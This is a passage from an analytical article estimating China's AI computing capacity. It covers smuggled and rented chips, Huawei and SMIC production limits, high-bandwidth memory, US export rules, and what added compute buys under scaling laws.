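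ChinaTalk's lower figure builds on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Zakaria added 312,000 H100e for 2025. The same calculation had given 240,000 for that year before the Supermicro indictment, which raised the estimate by 30%. Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation. Using Epoch AI's figure in the table would raise China's total only to about 3 million.

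It is less clear how useful smuggled chips are for training. One vendor said companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time, far fewer than a large training run needs, and Nvidia does not service clusters of smuggled chips. But diversion on the scale alleged at Supermicro could supply much larger clusters.

### Chinese chips and their foreign parts

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-designed compute. Zakaria counts 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together about 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is next with 470,000 chips, but these add only 70,500 H100e because each has about 15% of an H100's speed. Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller companies supply the rest. These figures are based on the makers' specifications, and few outsiders have measured how the chips perform in large clusters.

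Many of these chips were designed in China but not manufactured there. US government officials told CSIS that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had produced more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Because Huawei was under US sanctions, it ordered them through shell companies. A 910C contains two such dies, so the Huawei chips in Zakaria's count would need about 1.9 million. Huawei could therefore have built most of them with dies from TSMC, although it also had some from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. This makes the current stock a poor guide to what Huawei can produce without TSMC.

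American rules are now meant to block this route by requiring chipmakers to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. In November 2026 the US government narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Capacity rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy, including Nvidia's newest. In December 2025 Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 37,500 H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their latest language models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports these examples and adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's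 planned capacity in contracts lasting five to seven years.

Zakaria's estimate of about a million H100e comes from the spread of totals in a simulation that draws each uncertain quantity at random 200,000 times. The inputs are the known clusters and a guessed multiplier for undiscovered deals. The most important known cluster is one in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle.

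King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower bound was 670,000 H100e, based on reported deals. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted the chips owned by companies with no cloud business, by China and by American frontier labs, which left 9 million that anyone could rent. King thinks the true figure is near the lower bound, which would be consistent with Zakaria's.

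A cluster in Johor can train a model about as well as one in Shanghai, because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly with one another but not with engineers in Beijing. Zakaria doubted that Chinese labs could use this capacity for large-scale training, citing the delay in sending data between China and the foreign sites, but this objection seems mistaken. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Rented clusters often have the latest chips, so they may matter more for training than their share of total compute suggests.

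### A check from the demand side

The day after Zakaria's count, ChinaTalk published another estimate under the same title, by Nick Corvino, who started from the work that China's AI systems do. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino's calculation has four steps:

1. Serving all of China's chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generators and surveillance systems would take 237,000 H100e running without pause. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000.
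2. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino built this figure up from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, raised by half in case DeepSeek had understated them, and multiplied across some twenty organisations. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours, which implies 128,000 H100e.
3. Together these make about 558,000 H100e, the fewest chips that could do the work.
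4. At any moment, perhaps 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The match with Zakaria's total is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on an assumed percentage. The first three steps support only the minimum of 558,000. The last step multiplies that by five by assuming that the minimum is 20% of the total, a figure Corvino took from conversations and from ranges that others had proposed. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

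The 20% figure also seems low for a country so short of compute that Moonshot had to stop selling subscriptions within days of K3's launch. If Chinese companies keep more of their chips busy, either the country has fewer chips than ChinaTalk thinks or its AI systems do more work than Corvino assumed.

Zakaria's total of 1.8 million H100e, which excludes rented capacity, can also be roughly checked against a Chinese official's speech. According to a reader's comment on Zakaria's article, the official put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.

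### From the country to the lab

In April, China as a whole seemed to have about 60% more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But no Chinese lab had close to OpenAI's amount, because the national total is split among all the country's technology companies, many smaller firms and the state. Much of it is used to serve users or to rank videos and shopping results. Corvino thought China needed at least 558,000 H100e. Less than a quarter of that was for training, and he divided that portion among at least twenty organisations, some linked to the military.

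A lab also can't easily combine different kinds of chips in one training run. Huawei's chips need different software from Nvidia's, and the H20 is too slow for most large-scale training. Corvino expects Chinese labs to train on their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, which are only part of the stock. The important number for the race to the frontier is therefore how much compute a single lab can use.

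A December 2026 study by Pilz and Khan of IFP estimates that the five American developers with the most compute average 1.37 million B300e each, while the top five in China average 130,000. The ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18. A large gap supports IFP's case for export controls, but the interval covers most other recent estimates.

At 2.5 H100e per B300e, Pilz and Khan's estimate for the top five Chinese developers comes to about 1.6 million H100e, which would be nearly 60% of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million. The true share is probably smaller, because ChinaTalk's estimate is eight months older and China has gained chips since then. Pilz and Khan also find that Chinese companies rent about a third of their compute abroad, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 36%.

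The Chinese average hides very large differences:

| Developer | B300e | H100e (approx.) | American average as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of top five US developers | 1,370,000 | 3,400,000 | 1 |
| ByteDance's Seed | 350,000 | 875,000 | 4 |
| Average of top five Chinese developers | 130,000 | 325,000 | 10.5 |
| Average of the Chinese five without Seed | 75,000 | 190,000 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 88,000 | 39 |

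Seed has more than half of the Chinese group's compute. It has more than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and nearly as much as Meta had then. But the strongest Chinese model in the autumn of 2026 came from Moonshot.

DeepSeek's fleet of 35,000 B300e is small by American standards, but on paper the whole fleet could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining, which took 3.3 million chip-hours, in less than two days. The shortage instead affects everything else a lab does with chips.

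Estimates of the compute gap between the US and China vary with what they count. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says roughly 7 to 1. King's figure is more than 20 to 1, but it covers only the chips each country owns, which leaves out China's rented capacity. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* says that OpenAI may have as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That fits ChinaTalk's numbers for the end of 2025 if one counts only chips inside China, which came to 1.8 million H100e against OpenAI's 1.74 million.

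National totals would matter more if Beijing made companies pool their chips, a possibility Parrack considers. Even then, all the chips in ChinaTalk's count would amount to 1.1 million B300e, which is less than the average leading American developer has, according to Pilz and Khan. Pooling would also take chips from companies that need them to serve customers.

### Memory bandwidth

The 10 to 1 ratio measures arithmetic, which is the main limit in pretraining. When a model generates text, memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, matters more than arithmetic speed. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so the processor often finishes its calculations and waits for more data.

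Estimates of China's compute can vary widely depending on whether chips are compared by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. The H20, for example, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but Nvidia's specifications give it a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, against the H100's 3.35. China's 1.5 million H20s are therefore equivalent to 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.8 million in bandwidth.

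By this measure, the American advantage in Pilz and Khan's study falls from 10 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The 6 to 1 ratio better indicates how many users a lab can serve and also matters for reinforcement learning, while the 10 to 1 ratio is more relevant to pretraining.

### H200 sales

A Chinese company that wants to import H200s needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, refused nearly all applications for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. It now judges each application separately. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers and that the buyer screens its own users. The chips must also pass independent testing in the United States, and they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country for export to China.

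BIS licensed the sale of about 879,000 AI chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies applied to sell, according to export records released by a US House committee (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The licenses allowed Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. ByteDance and Tencent could also each buy 75,000 AMD chips through subsidiaries.

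However, the records, dated 11 May, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It had restricted imports of the H20 in 2025 after Washington allowed those sales again. In August 2026 it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licences. The United States by then allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place for them, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* noted that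 the city did not have the electricity to run them.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China, but did not explain why or for how long. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

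A stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that sum would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, and Kessler's testimony rules out large deliveries before mid-July. Of the 879,000 chips licensed by May, the House records list 300,000 as AMD's, which leaves at most about 579,000 for Nvidia. BIS may have licensed more since then, and Nvidia may not yet have recorded all the chips as sales, but the 600,000 figure could also be too high.

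The mainland probably has tens of thousands of H200s, which would add only one or two per cent to ChinaTalk's total. The whole stockpile, if it exists and Beijing lets it in, would add about a fifth. Chinese companies clearly want the chips. By late October, one quoted price for an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland was roughly triple the price a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

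### Smuggling enforcement

The United States still bars exports of newer chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells to China, and it enforces the ban mostly by prosecuting people who divert them. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow of chips. But selling these chips inside China is legal, which helps the smugglers.

House Democrats have asked for records that might show whether US officials mishandled the investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

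### The remote-access rule

The largest change in American policy is a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on chip exports by renting capacity in data centres in other countries. BIS (2026) announced the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November, although the public can comment until January 2027.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies if a data centre that already has the chips starts to serve such customers. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

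"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US export rules use. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 300 B300s, and Kimi K2's pretraining would take about six months on that many chips. The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones. A lab could in theory rent small amounts of compute in many separate data centres, but it could not easily combine them for one large run.

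Under the rule, BIS can still grant licences, and exporters are liable only for what they know about the final customer. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat could be serious for a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so for one content with its current hardware. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

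If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. The labs that rely most on foreign clusters would lose a larger share of their compute than that, including some of the newest chips they use.

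## How fast China can add compute

If Chinese companies lose much of the compute they rent abroad, they will depend more on chips made in China, mainly Huawei's. In a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about four times as many, and its chips are much faster. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

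If Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic production, all Chinese chip designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. That would be a large addition to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China in April, and about as much as Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia's output is only a rough proxy for America's, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

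In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said of China, "We're very, very close." Blablová and Rahman (2025) quote the remark in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* and disagree with it. Huang had a commercial reason to say China had nearly caught up, since that would make export limits look pointless. He was lobbying President Trump to allow sales of the H20 chip to China, and warned that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion.

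Huang's claim had some basis at the time. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. That trend has since reversed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's new Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027.

### Lithography

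Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine uses light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and American pressure has kept them out of China. Chinese chipmakers therefore rely on deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which has a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer details. A chipmaker can print even finer ones by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but this is slower and allows more errors.

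Even the DUV machines are mostly foreign. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled before export restrictions took effect, and recommends caution about announcements of Chinese breakthroughs.

China has begun to make its own immersion machines. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, leads the work, and the plan is to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). By late July, Aishengna had delivered its first five, and chipmakers were testing them in their factories (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). These machines are designed for 28-nanometre chips,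 several generations behind the processes SMIC uses for AI chips. For now, they are mainly insurance in case Western governments stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines in China.

China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it has not produced working chips and is years from production. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a separate 15-watt Chinese light source, whereas ASML's commercial machines use light sources of 250 watts or more. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. China could move faster than ASML did, because it knows the design works and can hire people who have worked on it. But chipmakers would still need time to bring a finished machine into mass production. Epoch AI expects Chinese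 versions of the advanced machines to arrive only after 2030.

### Yields at SMIC

SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation of chips. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of a Huawei phone, found that SMIC had used N+3 for the phone's main processor. AI chips are harder to make because they are much larger, and one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work (the yield) is:

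yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Smaller dies have higher yields. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone dies measuring 137 mm² work. With the same density of defects, 35% of 400 mm² dies and 18% of 665 mm² dies would work. Each die in Huawei's previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, measured about 665 mm². Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the Ascend 950, and it shrank the chip's two dies to about 400 mm² each. In Epoch AI's example, this would double the usable silicon from a wafer. The smaller dies also made the 950 slower than the 910C, at about half an H100e instead of three quarters by Epoch AI's measure.

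Optimists argue that SMIC can still make plenty of dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascends, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei is also building its own factories. *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (Design & Reuse, 2026) cites sources of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei who put China's current output much lower, at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. They described plans for 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030.

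Even 20,000 wafers a month would probably be enough for now. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². If 35% of them work, a wafer yields about 25 chips at two dies each, so making a million Ascend 950s a year would take about 3,300 wafers a month. At a yield of 10%, the same output would take about 12,000 wafers a month, leaving only about 8,000 for phones and other chip designers.

The actual yields are uncertain. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50% at SMIC for 7-nanometre chips, against 90% at TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports only about 20% for the AI chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 is not viable for large AI chips because too few would work, while Epoch AI believes that Huawei uses it for the 950. Both could be right if Huawei tolerates losses that an ordinary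 company would not. Another TechInsights analysis, *The $100 Billion Question*, suggests that smaller dies and advanced packaging could make Chinese AI chips commercially viable, which is close to what Huawei has done. According to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, governments in China also help decide how much of the country's advanced capacity each designer gets, so Huawei can get wafers for reasons other than profit.

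### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tightest limit. Leading AI chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and connects to it through thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all of the world's HBM.

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China, but gave companies about a month to comply. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that month, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output for that year depends on where the memory comes from:

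| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would have Chinese HBM. Half would have memory with less than half the bandwidth of an H100's. Huawei intends these chips for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. They are much less suitable for generating text, and therefore for reinforcement learning.

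Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. They also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They knew that Huawei could use slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models, so they underestimated Huawei's chip production. Patel and colleagues openly argue for tighter controls on HBM, but their forecast of HBM supply has held up well.

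According to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026. HBM3E brought in most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips met specifications, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests its product performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4. The Ascend 950DT needs at least HBM3, so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 may be too high unless CXMT was already making HBM3 in quantity.

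Other Chinese chip designers compete with Huawei for memory and SMIC wafers, so they add less to the national total than their plans suggest. Cambricon set a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026. Popa (2026) reported in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's sales missed expectations in the autumn as chip supply tightened. Reuters had found in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised their prices by 20% to 50%.

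### Packaging and LogicFolding

In the packaging stage, a factory mounts the processor dies and the memory on a shared base that connects them. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's supply chain because Chinese companies have decades of experience with it. But larger packages fail more often, and a failure can waste scarce memory as well as good processors.

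Nvidia's packages are growing too, and its dies are denser. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to be Huawei's first chip with a peak speed close to that of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. That would leave Huawei about four years behind.

Huawei's long-term answer is a technique it calls LogicFolding. The manufacturer splits a circuit between two dies and bonds one on top of the other with dense copper contacts. This fits up to twice as many transistors into the same area without making them smaller. It also shortens some of the wires, so signals arrive sooner and take less power. Huawei aims to use LogicFolding to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

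The first folded Ascend is not due until 2030, because stacking is much harder with large, hot dies. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone dies work, so about half of all stacked pairs would have two good dies. With 800 mm² dies, fewer than 2% of pairs would, even before bonding failures. An AI chip also draws hundreds of watts, compared with around 10 for a phone processor, so its inner layers are hard to cool. Huawei is therefore practising on several generations of phone chips, which it sells by the tens of millions. It reports a 54% increase in density for the first one, in 2026, although it folded only the most critical parts.

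American export controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment Huawei needs, so the plan is credible. They do cover some tools for making connections through the silicon, which matter more for stacks of three or more layers. Nvidia will reportedly stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, on a process about twice as dense as SMIC's. LogicFolding could keep Huawei from falling further behind, but it would need to work better than Nvidia's version to close the gap.

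### Larger clusters

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links 8,192 chips into a single high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. On paper, one SuperPoD provides about 4,100 H100e of compute, as much as roughly 23 racks of B300s.

The two designs also connect their chips differently. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, about 0.9 terabytes per second. In the SuperPoD, each chip can send data into the network at about 1 terabyte per second, but messages to distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested. Good software can keep most traffic between neighbours. The design suits mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Engineers can spread the parameters over many chips, and most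 of the resulting messages are very small. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the system works on other tasks.

Clusters can make better use of Huawei's chips, but they do not increase the supply. Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill about 180 SuperPoDs. In September Huawei moved one version of the Ascend 960 up to the first quarter of 2027, but cut the planned size of the system that uses it from 15,488 chips to 4,096. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, cites experts who attribute the cut to shortages of production capacity and HBM. Huawei acknowledged that it could not meet even Chinese demand.

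### Software and domestic training runs

Nvidia's software, CUDA, has had almost two decades of use and bug fixes. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. They also examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware.

Training a language model on Chinese chips is possible. The speech-technology company iFlytek reportedly did it first, with its Spark 3.5 model in January 2024, and followed with a reasoning model, Spark X1, a year later. Huawei has also trained models on its own chips, but the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips, while Blablová and Rahman put frontier training at hundreds of thousands. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with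 help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips to run models for users and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

CANN could improve quickly. Chinese labs are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to find and fix its faults, and they can tell Huawei what their next models will need. The Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, which should make it easier to move software from CUDA to CANN. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips and has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers.

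Better software would make the existing chips more useful, but its effect would be limited. Even if it doubled the useful work from every Ascend chip while Nvidia's software did not improve, the chips Huawei produces in 2026 would do less than 8% as much useful work as Nvidia's.

### Output in 2028 and 2030

To see what Huawei could produce without foreign parts, Epoch AI modelled a case in which it has only Chinese HBM. The gap with Nvidia is then the product of two smaller gaps, one in the amount of usable memory and the other in how much compute each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

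| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |

By 2028 CXMT would have far more capacity and better yields, so the memory gap would shrink. But Nvidia would move to much faster chips over the same two years, which would cancel most of the gain. In 2028 Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million H100e and Huawei just under a million, about 1% as much. Huawei's output would be only slightly higher than its 880,000 H100e in 2026, because growth in Chinese memory would mostly replace the exhausted stockpile, smuggled HBM and slower memory.

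The ninefold gap is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its 2028 chips will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes per chip, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If each chip has more memory, Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same supply, and its advantage would be smaller, though still more than 20-fold at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

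Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's share. If Huawei used ten times as much of it as Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Even without a memory limit, Huawei would have trailed Nvidia in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM it could have made over five million Ascend 910Cs that year. These would equal about 3.8 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's output.

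China's prospects look better towards 2030. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers process two million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least 12 times its output in the 2028 case. That is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

The catch-up argument requires Chinese compute to grow faster than American compute. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output grows faster than Nvidia's, from 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028. If that share kept doubling every two years, Huawei would match Nvidia around 2041. Huawei would catch up much sooner in the 2030 scenario, but that scenario depends on very fast expansion by memory makers that had only just begun to produce HBM in 2026.

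### Electricity, construction and capital

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce only part of their rated power, but the difference is still very large.

China can also build quickly. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024.

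Cheap and plentiful power helps China use less efficient chips. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, an Ascend 910C performs about half as many operations per unit of energy as Nvidia's B200. But more electricity does not make up for a shortage of chips. If each AI chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, Huawei's entire output in 2026 would need 3 gigawatts, less than 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024.

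On the same assumption, the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia makes in 2026 would need about 12 gigawatts, six times as much as OpenAI's whole fleet drew at the end of 2025. Power would limit the United States if chips arrived faster than companies could connect data centres to the grid or build their own generators. This is less likely because companies can put some of their chips in other countries and because newer chips do more with the same power. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation.

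An American power shortage would also have to be extreme for China to catch up soon. In 2026, customers would have to leave more than 95% of Nvidia's new compute idle for Huawei's output to match the rest. But if Huawei produced 15 million H100e a year by 2030, and power shortages held American additions to 23 million, those additions would be only about 1.5 times Huawei's output. The American power supply would also matter more if Washington and Beijing let China import large numbers of advanced chips, since China could power them quickly.

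American companies have more capital to invest. Alibaba's three-year investment plan comes to about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Their suppliers have more capital too. China's main state chip fund has put $2 billion into CXMT, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories through 2030, according to Epoch AI.

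More money would not help Chinese labs much in the short run. An Ascend 950DT probably costs around $20,000, so half of Alibaba's yearly budget would buy about 440,000 of them, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 in 2026. While memory is this scarce, Chinese companies that spend more on domestic chips will mostly bid up the price. Spending on memory factories could help more, but those take years to reach full production.

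## What more compute buys

If a Chinese lab trained its next model with ten times as much compute, the model would, by a rough estimate, gain about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), slightly more than the 14 points that the frontier gains in a year. The best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, so the lab would move ahead if its American rivals did not improve. But they are adding compute too. The simplest calculation of how many months of lag a given shortage of compute should cause gives a much longer lag than observers have measured.

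### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's errors decline as the model and its training data grow. In pretraining, the measure of error is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known law in 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, although other researchers have since disputed the exact values.

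For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and the loss is about 1.94. Ten times as much compute allows roughly 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, which lowers the loss to 1.86. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss. The rate depends on the data and the setup. In the small experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a tenfold increase removed only about 19%.

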